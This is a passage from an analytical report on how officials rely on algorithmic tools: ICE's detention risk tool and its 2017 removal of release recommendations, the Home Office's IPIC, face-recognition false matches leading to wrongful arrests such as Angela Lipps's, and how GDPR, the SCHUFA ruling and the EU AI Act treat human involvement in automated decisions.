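In January 2014, ICE headquarters told field offices that it was aligning the tool's recommendations more closely with its priorities and with the decisions staff were making. It wanted supervisors to need fewer overrides. The new version gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low rating for danger to the public. Evans and Koulish also found that the tool had once referred cases with two medium ratings to a supervisor but later recommended detention without bond.

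According to Vice's summary of the inspector general's report, staff overrode nearly 22% of the tool's recommendations in its first year and 7.6% after the 2014 changes. The first figure lies between Koulish and Calvo's 30% and 15%, so the two accounts are at least compatible. Supervisors probably made these overrides, though Vice attributes them to ICE officers. Supervisors had the final decision, and the 2014 memo was about their overrides.

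On these figures, agreement rose from about 78% to 92%. The tool had been changed to bring its recommendations closer to staff decisions, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that staff deferred to it more. For example, a supervisor who detained a man with an old conviction against the tool's advice in 2013 could make the same decision in 2014 and be counted as agreeing with it. An agency can always raise agreement this way, whether or not the tool becomes more accurate. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind ICE's choice of risk factors and weights, but received no documents showing where the factors and weights came from.

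ICE edited the scoring to suit policy as well as staff preferences. In February 2015, it replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors, such as ties to a home and a community, with questions about recent entry, recent deportation orders and visa abuse, to match the administration's new enforcement priorities. A supervisor who saw a high flight risk might have assumed that the person had few local ties, when the rating mainly reflected the date they had crossed the border.

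One of the 2015 changes made the tool more lenient. Under the old scoring, two traffic offences in five years were enough for a medium public-safety rating. The new version stopped counting most traffic offences, which mattered for people living in states that would not give them a driving licence.

### Dissent before the 2016 election

With the next major version, which ICE used from May 2015, dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% by the end of October 2016. The scoring did not change in that time, so the staff, the cases or both must explain the increase. Koulish and Calvo point to the approaching presidential election. As it came closer, staff objected more often when the tool rated someone a low risk to public safety, but no more often when it gave a high rating.

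Koulish and Calvo examined this gap using Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups into a part that measured characteristics can explain and a remainder. The characteristics here were the flight-risk rating, the office, its caseload and the time left until the election.

| | Early version (2.3) | Later version (6.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent from low public-safety ratings | 32.6% | 20.3% |
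| Dissent from high public-safety ratings | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Explained by measured characteristics | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Unexplained | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Staff almost stopped rejecting high ratings but still rejected about a fifth of the low ones. Koulish and Calvo's term for the unexplained part, "punitive bias", is too strong because that part includes the effects of everything the model left out. An officer who reads about a recent threat in a file may have a good reason to reject a low rating, but that rejection would still count as bias under their label.

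The study also covers the 44 days around 26 September 2016, when the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Staff dissented from 26% of low public-safety ratings over that period, but from 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% on the day after that. The people under arrest are very unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in two days. But the size of the jump is uncertain, because the study's regression table gives a much lower overall rate of dissent for the same weeks.

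ICE staff became less likely to dissent from the software in 2013 and more likely to in 2016, although the kind of tool and the requirement to explain themselves stayed the same. Like Virginia's judges, they did not simply defer more over time. When enough officers felt strongly about an outcome, having to write a justification did not stop them from dissenting.

### The end of the release recommendation

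On 25 January 2017, President Trump signed two executive orders that called for more immigration detention. ICE staff reviewed the tool's rules to see which needed to change. Their slides, dated 1 June, which ICE (2018) released to a BuzzFeed News journalist, show how many rules led to each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Rules before | Rules after |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 31 | 31 |
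| Detain | 35 | 41 |

The change took effect on 5 June 2017. An email to the heads of field offices the next day said that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with the two orders. It asked them to tell their staff about the update and suggested looking at the training materials. It did not mention that the tool could no longer recommend release. An officer who read only the email could have kept assuming that a detention recommendation meant the tool had found a risk that justified detention.

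The slides also state that the output is only a recommendation, which a supervisor may accept or override. That was formally true before and after the change. A supervisor could still release anyone the law allowed ICE to release, but the tool no longer recommended release.

Accounts differ on whether the tool stopped recommending bond in 2015. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which analysed ICE's data for a lawsuit, dates the change to about February 2015 (NYCLU, 2020), and *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) also gives 2015. But an ICE spokesman told Vice in 2018 that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility. ICE's own slides support the 2015 date, since they list only release, detention and referral to a supervisor as possible recommendations.

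### What the 2017 change reveals about deference

Because the change was sudden, Hausman could measure how much the recommendation mattered. He compared decisions shortly before 5 June 2017 with decisions shortly after, a method called regression discontinuity in time. People whom ICE arrested in late May and mid-June were probably much alike, and the same officers handled them. If releases dropped sharply on the day the software changed, the software change is the most likely cause. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would provide much weaker evidence, because a new president, new orders and different arrests could all have affected the results.

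Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions, so ICE detained about 50 more people in every 1,000. Evans and Koulish report that the tool guided at least 350,000 decisions a year. If the effect lasted a whole year at that volume, ICE would detain about 17,500 more people, although Hausman's estimate applies only to the period around the change.

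An agreement rate would have shown almost none of this. Officers had virtually never overridden a detention recommendation before June 2017, and they did so only slightly more often afterwards, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Their rate of agreement with detention recommendations therefore stayed close to 100% throughout. Hausman could see the effect by comparing the later decisions with earlier ones, in which the tool had given officers different advice about similar people.

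At ICE, supervisors' review brought final decisions closer to the tool's recommendations. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool and ordered release. This cancelled some of the officers' extra dissent, which was a small sign of independent judgment. Many agencies present a second human reviewer as a safeguard against excessive trust in software.

The study cannot show which part of the update had the largest effect. ICE also changed how the tool calculated flight risk. The old version distinguished people who entered illegally before 2014 from those who entered later, and the slides include a proposal to drop that distinction. Hausman reports that referrals to supervisors fell by two-thirds, although the slides show the same 31 referral rules before and after the update. These can both be true, because higher flight-risk ratings could have moved many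 people from a referral rule to a detention rule without any change to the referral rules themselves.

The method also assumes that nothing else affecting releases changed at the same time. The email of 6 June may break this assumption, because a message about the president's orders could have made some supervisors stricter regardless of what appeared on their screens. ICE's data contain no demographic information, so Hausman could not test whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

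The study also does not show why officers agreed with the tool. Some may have trusted its assessment of risk, while others may have recognised a new policy and obeyed it, or expected their supervisor to reverse any release.

ICE's staff do not always follow the tool's recommendations. The 2017 change pushed them in a direction many of them already preferred, and when the tool still recommended release, they overrode it more than half the time. If an administration rewrote the rules to recommend release for most people, officers might be willing to write the explanations needed to override it.

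### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The Home Office's IPIC tool also makes it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it. According to Privacy International, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. This comes from material the Home Office released after the long disclosure dispute.

The Home Office replies that a person remains responsible for each decision. ICE's spokesman similarly told Vice in 2018 that deportation officers always make the final custody decisions. Hausman's estimates suggest that a software update had by then cut releases by about half. Both statements may accurately describe who has the authority to decide, but they leave out how much harder the agency has made one decision than the other.

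Accepting a single recommendation has less serious consequences with IPIC. An ICE supervisor who accepts one may send someone to a detention centre, whereas the Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next. An official who accepts a weak recommendation can still read the file and find no reason to act.

A prioritised list also sets a default that the accept and reject buttons do not capture, because officials work on the cases the tool puts in front of them. If the tool wrongly leaves a case out or ranks it near the bottom, nobody has to accept or reject anything, and no explanation appears in the record. A person wrongly given high priority might benefit from an official's rejection, but someone who would have benefited from an official's review has no similar safeguard if the tool ranks them too low.

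The Home Office could remove the imbalance by asking officials for a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, though those with long lists of cases would probably paste in the same sentence each time. Having a second official examine a random sample of the cases where IPIC's recommendation was accepted, without seeing that recommendation, might be a better use of staff time. The department would then learn how often its staff accept recommendations that a colleague would have rejected.

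### The two tools since then

ICE staff have not always explained their rejections, although ICE requires them to. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 report by the same inspector general, which found that ICE had not assessed 33% of the people it detained. Nine of its 25 field offices completed fewer than three-quarters of the required assessments, while ten completed at least 90%.

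HSToday reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people and ICE released 11,754 of them, an agreement rate of about 96.5%. The inspector general examined a sample of 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them (71%). Either the written explanation is less of a burden than it appears, or staff skip it when they release people against the tool's advice.

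The inspector general was worried about the release of dangerous people. Of the 11,754 people, the tool had rated 328 as a high risk to public safety and 11,608 as a high flight risk. But Koulish and Evans found in earlier data that the tool gave most high flight-risk ratings automatically to people in fast-track deportation procedures, including asylum seekers with family in the United States and good reason to attend their hearings.

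The audit sampled only releases that went against the tool. Staff who read its findings will learn that an auditor may ask them to defend a release, but they have little reason to expect the same question about a detention that the tool recommended. An audit meant to improve record-keeping can therefore make staff more afraid of being blamed for a mistaken release.

No one at ICE was clearly responsible for the tool during those years. The office that oversaw it disbanded in January 2017, a few months before the tool stopped recommending release, and ICE never gave the job to anyone else. The agency also had no formal policy on how to use the tool. The inspector general recommended that ICE adopt a policy and make an office responsible for the tool. The inspector general has since closed the first recommendation, but the second was still open when its status was last listed.

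Much less is known about IPIC. There appears to be no public figure for how often officials accept its recommendations, how long they spend on each one, or how often a manager reverses a rejection. The software already records whether an official accepts or rejects a recommendation, so the Home Office could probably publish the acceptance rate without revealing anything about whom it plans to deport.

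## Face-recognition matches and the step from lead to arrest

Officials who use ICE's tool or IPIC already know whose case they are looking at. In most police face-recognition searches, officers have a picture of an unknown person and the software suggests who it might be.

### From a photograph to a name

A search starts with a probe image, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the image into a list of numbers, called a template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs, and ranks the closest matches. An officer or analyst then reviews the list and either picks the person who seems to be in the probe image or decides that nobody on the list matches.

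The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed for a man whom police arrested after a false match, explains that the similarity value measures how close two templates are, so a value of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person. The scale varies by product, and some run from 0 to 1,000. A list of possible matches may contain dozens or even hundreds of people. If the culprit is not in the database, all of them are innocent. Otherwise, at most one is the culprit, and that person may be far from the top.

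Image quality also matters. Databases consist largely of driving licence photographs and mugshots, in which people face the camera in good light, but a probe image may be dark and blurred, with the face turned away. The software has also already removed everyone who looks clearly different, which weakens the officer's check as a safeguard. According to the complaint, even professional face examiners have made errors about 30% of the time in simulated tasks.

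### How an accurate search can return mostly innocent people

Florida's shared police database holds about 40 million images (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). Suppose police run 100 searches on a database of that size, with one photograph per person. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database in 50 of those searches, and that the software lists 45 of those 50 culprits as possible matches. The number of innocent people it lists then depends on how often an innocent person's photograph passes the match threshold.

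| Chance that an innocent person's photograph passes | Innocent people returned | Culprits returned | Innocent share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4,000 | 45 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 400 | 45 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 40 | 45 | 47% |

In the middle row, the software wrongly accepts only one innocent face in 10 million, yet nine out of ten people it returns are innocent. A stricter threshold would shorten the lists but also miss some of the 45 culprits.

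Officers will pay most attention to the top of the list, where a candidate is more likely to be the culprit. Suppose the software always ranks the culprit first when it finds them. In the middle row, the top candidate would then be correct in 45 searches. About 54 of the other 55 searches would also return somebody, but the top candidate would be innocent. So an officer who always chose the first name would be wrong a little more than half the time.

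These error rates are invented, and real ones vary with the product and the picture. But a larger database generally contains more people who look like the culprit, so adding photographs can make a false match more likely, even though it also makes the culprit easier to find.

### The lead-only rule

American police policies commonly treat a face-recognition match as an investigative lead, which officers must check before they arrest anyone. The police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, have had such a rule since April 2022. Their order describes results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires the agency to make its own identification.

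The rule makes sense because a list with the culprit near the top is useful to a detective who can check the names in other ways. But it does not define what counts as checking. According to the complaint, the Jacksonville Beach order did not specify what other evidence officers needed before arranging a photo line-up or applying for a warrant, or what they had to tell the judge about the software.

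In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky gave the rule some constitutional force. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective who, he said, relied only on a face match to identify him as a cheque fraudster. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. That principle may not help many other people, because police usually have something else that looks like corroboration.

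### When a line-up repeats the match

Often the other evidence is a witness who picks the suspect from a set of photographs. The police normally place the suspect's photograph among "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. But if the suspect came from a face search, the software selected that person for resembling the culprit. The fillers resemble the suspect, so they will usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. A witness who honestly remembers the culprit may therefore pick the suspect even if the suspect is innocent.

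We can estimate how much this weakens the evidence with another set of invented numbers. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by seven. For a top candidate from the middle row above, that would raise the chance of guilt from 45% to about 85%. But if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4 and the chance of guilt goes from 45% to 54%, even though the witness may sound just as certain.

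Robert Dillon's lawyers write in the Florida complaint that a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. By their account, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of the man through the state database and reported a "93% match" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. They believe the pictures were phone photographs of a screen playing the security video.

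The restaurant manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. She knew the suspect as a regular customer, but she was busy during the incident and did not hear everything he said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl the photographs.

The officer's warrant application mentioned face recognition and repeated the 93% figure without explaining it. According to the complaint, it left out that the suspect was a regular customer, that licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around that date, and that Dillon had denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The application also said that the manager had chosen the same man as the software, which would look to a judge like two separate identifications. Dillon's lawyers made these allegations in June 2026, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026)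 has since replaced the original text. Prosecutors had dropped the charges.

In another case, any mention of software was lost before the evidence reached a court. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face-recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. He told two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams.

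Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, say police then hid their reliance on the software when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail. A judge cannot ask about the quality of a search that nobody has mentioned, and in two of the counties even the detectives may not have known that a search had been run.

Detroit no longer lets officers request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up, after a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. Indiana has a similar law. These rules are better than a general warning that a match is only a lead, because they specify which evidence is not enough.

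### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a commercial service with billions of pictures copied from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police told CNN that the software had found a potential suspect with similar features and that they had shared the report with Fargo police (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*).

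In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted that Fargo detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also run a face-recognition search on the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* quotes his explanation that someone who uses a fake ID is not necessarily the person in its photograph. So even a correct match to the ID photograph could have led the police to the wrong woman.

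A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). The charging document described her as appearing to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour, according to records obtained by the broadcaster WDAY and relayed in flyingpenguin's blog post *Clear View of Police Using AI to Jail an Innocent Woman*. The detective compared the right pictures, but software had already selected Lipps based on her face, and none of the listed features placed her in North Dakota.

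A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and that nobody interviewed her. After officers took her to Fargo, her lawyer found bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Police could have looked for such records before they asked for a warrant. Prosecutors told the detective about the new evidence on 12 December. He, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest.

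The match may not explain all of those 163 days. Part of her detention in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Fargo police said they could not tell whether the violations or an extradition dispute caused the delay. However, Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* reports an email showing that six Fargo detectives learned of her arrest in July.

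West Fargo police received the same match but charged nobody, because they did not think they had enough evidence. The two departments were investigating different thefts and may have had different information, so their decisions are not directly comparable. Still, West Fargo's decision suggests that the software's output did not make the arrest inevitable.

In its answer to Lipps's lawsuit, the city of Fargo denies that the detective presented her as positively identified or failed to investigate further. It admits that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. In December 2026, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* reported that the city had asked a federal court to dismiss the case.

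Zibolski said the Fargo police department's leaders had not known that West Fargo had bought the system and would not have allowed its use. But West Fargo police say they received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use it, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fargo has since banned the use of information from West Fargo's system, and a commander now reviews all face-recognition identifications every month.

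### At least 16 known wrongful arrests

As of April 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in June. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report.

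The real number is probably higher, because cases can take years to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case was not widely known until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, and her case did not become public for almost five years. Defendants who never learn that police ran a face-recognition search also have no reason to attribute their arrest to it.

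Yu and Wessler report that in at least seven of the cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up that followed a face search. In others, an officer only compared the photographs. Police also missed some obvious differences. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. In New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

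Checking the match more carefully would not prevent every mistake. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated the arrest of a man she calls Nick, whom police identified from photographs that an impersonator had used. In a case like that, police can arrest the wrong man even if the software matches the face correctly, so they would need separate evidence of who committed the crime.

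These cases show how a match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many arrests followed a face search and how many of those were mistaken. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson point out in Salon that no public registry tracks how widely American police use AI tools. Dividing the 16 known cases since 2019 by the number of searches, which exceeds 8,000 a month in Florida's system alone, would give a tiny but misleading error rate, because many searches presumably lead to no arrest. The ACLU also represents some of the people on its list and has no reason to collect cases in which officers checked a match and correctly rejected it.

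### Live face recognition in Britain

British police also use face recognition to search stored photographs, but they are better known for using it live. Software compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When it reports a match, an officer compares the faces and decides whether to stop the person.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, suggests asking what evidence would connect a person to an offence without the software's match. If someone is on a watchlist because a court has issued a warrant, the warrant remains, and the officer only has to confirm the person's identity. In Lipps's case, no public record shows evidence against her that did not begin with the match. An officer who gets a watchlist match in the street can also ask for a name and documents before making an arrest. A false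 match can still lead to an unjustified stop, but the mistake is easier to correct.

A published error rate can mislead even for live systems. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. They reported an error rate of 0.0009%, which is wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which was 3.8% in this trial.

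In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the leading British case, the Court of Appeal found that the force had used live face recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near its cameras in Cardiff twice, once in a shopping street and once at a protest. The court held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Officers make these choices before any match, so carefully checking each alert would not have solved the problem.

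The court also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate. South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes for people of a particular race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the court did not think this was enough, partly because people also misidentify faces. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from its duty.

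Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The Supreme Court of Canada had likewise made an institution responsible for checking the psychological tests it used in *Ewert*. But the court in *Bridges* did not ban live face recognition. It rejected Bridges's argument that the use had been disproportionate, so a force with clearer rules and proper testing could continue using it.

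The National Physical Laboratory has since tested live face recognition for differences between groups. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, examined its false alerts and found that it had arrested only people on its watchlists. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, mention both studies but say that recent events have called their findings into question. They describe British regulation of police AI as mainly voluntary. Central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, but police forces need not, and forces had published only two by 2025.

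The main police argument for face recognition is that it helps them find people. The Home Office reported that live face recognition helped the Metropolitan Police locate people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. That figure does not show how many of those people officers would have found anyway, or how many arrests led to a conviction. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that police are adopting new technologies, including AI, with little evidence that they work.

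Searches of stored photographs can also help when police have no suspect. Fargo police sent the correct surveillance pictures, which showed the woman who committed the thefts, to a state intelligence centre with trained staff, and the centre gave them other possible suspects. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any of these people committed the thefts.

People with different views of the police may accept live face recognition under certain conditions. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias. All three groups that returned a form on live face recognition rated it medium risk, suitable only in specific contexts with rigorous checks. All four groups that assessed tools for predicting individuals' risk rejected them. The organisers recruited mainly through networks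 working on race and policing, so the participants are not a representative sample of the public.

British police also use face recognition to search stored photographs. The Home Office reported more than 25,000 such searches each month on the Police National Database. The known American wrongful arrests came from this kind of search, and the 962 London arrests from live use do not show how often it points British detectives to the wrong person.

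## When human involvement changes which law applies

When a police force calls a face-recognition match a lead, it implies that a person makes the decision. Immigration agencies make similar claims. According to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, British officials have testified that the immigration system does not use risk profiling to make solely automated decisions, and Australian officials have said that a person always makes the final decision.

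In several legal systems, an agency's duties to the person affected depend on whether software makes the decision alone. If it does, the agency may need a law that permits this, and the person may have a right to an explanation and a human review. If an official decides with the software's help, some of these requirements no longer apply. An agency therefore has a legal reason to say that its officials use their own judgment, even if it has never measured whether they do.

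| Rule | Who must follow it | When the stricter duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies and most public bodies in the EU | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Police and prosecutors in the EU | Software alone makes a decision with adverse legal effects or other significant effects |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations in the UK | A decision with serious effects has no meaningful human involvement |
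| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Canadian federal departments | The decision could have a large impact on people |

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must then protect the person's interests, which normally means letting them put their case to a human and contest the result. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

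The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, governs police investigations. Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR's right of access, the directive's does not cover information about the logic behind these decisions. Someone subject to a solely automated police decision can therefore demand less information than someone turned down by a bank's software.

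Both articles cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose software flags a man for extra checks and an officer confirms the flag after three seconds. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a token gesture like this does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. To rely on this, the man would need to know that the review took three seconds, but the file will usually show only that an officer confirmed the flag.

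### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

One body can also produce a score while another formally makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this kind of arrangement in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German company that calculated the credit score. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

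If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody could give OQ the explanation she wanted. The lender did not have the formula, and SCHUFA, which did, was not the one deciding. The court considered this gap a good reason not to read Article 22 narrowly.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's score came from automated profiling. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU concluded that when a lender draws strongly on a score and the score plays a determining role, producing the score is itself the decision. This holds even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

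Under the ruling, SCHUFA can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The German court had serious doubts about the national law that might have provided an exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of lenders' behaviour. According to that account, low scores led to refusals in "almost all cases", which, like the 95% for VioGén, is an agreement rate without a baseline. The CJEU could accept this finding, but a court that has to make it itself will need better evidence.

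### Would a police or border score count?

Suppose an EU consulate's software marks visa applications green or red, and its officers refuse 90 of every 100 red ones. An applicant could argue that the officers draw strongly on the colour. The consulate might answer that red applications are weaker, and that its officers would have refused 88 of every 100 without seeing the colour. If so, the colour added only two refusals per hundred, even though the refusal rate resembles the one in SCHUFA.

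Only the consulate could run the comparison that would settle the argument. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, so the applicant could argue that the consulate must produce the evidence. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

The CJEU also stressed that SCHUFA involved three parties. An agency that runs its own software both makes the decision and has the formula, so a court might see less need to treat the score as a separate decision. But the applicant could still get no explanation, because this rule requires the agency to explain the logic only if the decision counts as automated.

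SCHUFA is harder to apply to VioGén. VioGén's score helps determine how much protection a woman gets, which could certainly affect her significantly. However, police work to prevent violence probably falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, and SCHUFA interpreted the GDPR. The two laws' articles on automated decisions are similar enough for a court to apply the same reasoning, but part of the argument would be missing, because the CJEU relied on the GDPR's right to learn about the logic of such decisions, a right the directive does not contain.

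Spain could also point out that a person shapes VioGén's score, because an officer interviews the woman and fills in the form. OQ's credit score involved no comparable human input. If a court still treated VioGén's score as a decision, Spain could keep the system by passing a law that authorises it and guarantees human intervention.

Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, write that the CJEU has not yet addressed automated decisions directly and comprehensively. This overlooks the SCHUFA judgment but reasonably describes the law on scores that public bodies produce for themselves. The law on airline passenger data is clearer. In 2017, the court reviewed a planned EU-Canada agreement on this data and required someone to re-examine every match individually, by non-automated means, before it could harm a traveller. This check was one of several conditions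 for using the software, along with reliable, non-discriminatory criteria.

### The AI Act's ban on crime prediction

The EU's AI Act applies to software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Human involvement can still take a system outside some of the Act's rules. Article 5 bans AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they base the assessment solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since February 2025.

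The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A police force could not use AI to predict which residents will become burglars from their age, neighbourhood and friends, but a detective who has found a man's fingerprints at a burglary could use AI to help assess his part in it. This exception is harder to meet than the "solely" test in Article 22 of the GDPR because it requires evidence as well as human involvement.

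A reoffending score is hard to classify because it uses verifiable facts, a person's past convictions, to predict future crime. An agency could argue that a score built on convictions does not rest solely on profiling. A critic could reply that using convictions to predict someone's behaviour is profiling.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act lists police, border and court uses that normally count as high-risk and carry the heaviest duties. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a later assessment. The developer initially judges whether the system qualifies and must document the reasons.

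This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Without that limit, it could have been very wide, since agencies often describe their tools as preparation for a human decision. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate things like a person's reliability or behaviour, and a risk score almost always does that. An agency that uses an AI risk score can therefore rarely avoid the high-risk rules by having an official make the final decision.

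The exemption is more useful for software that does not evaluate anyone. An EU agency with an AI version of Chinook, the Canadian tool that condenses visa files, might claim the exemption by calling the tool preparatory. Kastanas and Pavlidis point to a related gap in the Act, which can release a listed system from the high-risk duties if it proves harmless in use, but does not automatically extend them to an unlisted system that proves harmful.

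### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. It also mentions automation bias by name and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. This is a fairly modest aim, because an officer can know about automation bias and still lack the time to check a score. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a wrong output.

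The rule is more specific for remote biometric identification, which can include police searches using a face from security footage. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. But where EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can exempt police, migration and border agencies from this requirement.

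Checks by two officers would prevent some careless mistakes. They would have been less help to Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman whom Fargo police wrongly arrested, because a second officer would have seen the same resemblance as the first.

Article 26 applies to the agencies that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs. When police search for a face from recorded footage, they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. This rule might have helped Lipps, but the meaning of "solely" is open to dispute here too. The Fargo detective compared the faces himself, and a European force could claim that such a comparison was a second basis for the arrest.

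Kastanas and Pavlidis add that public bodies, including courts and police forces, must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. They consider this unusual because administrative law in many member states does not require an assessment in advance.

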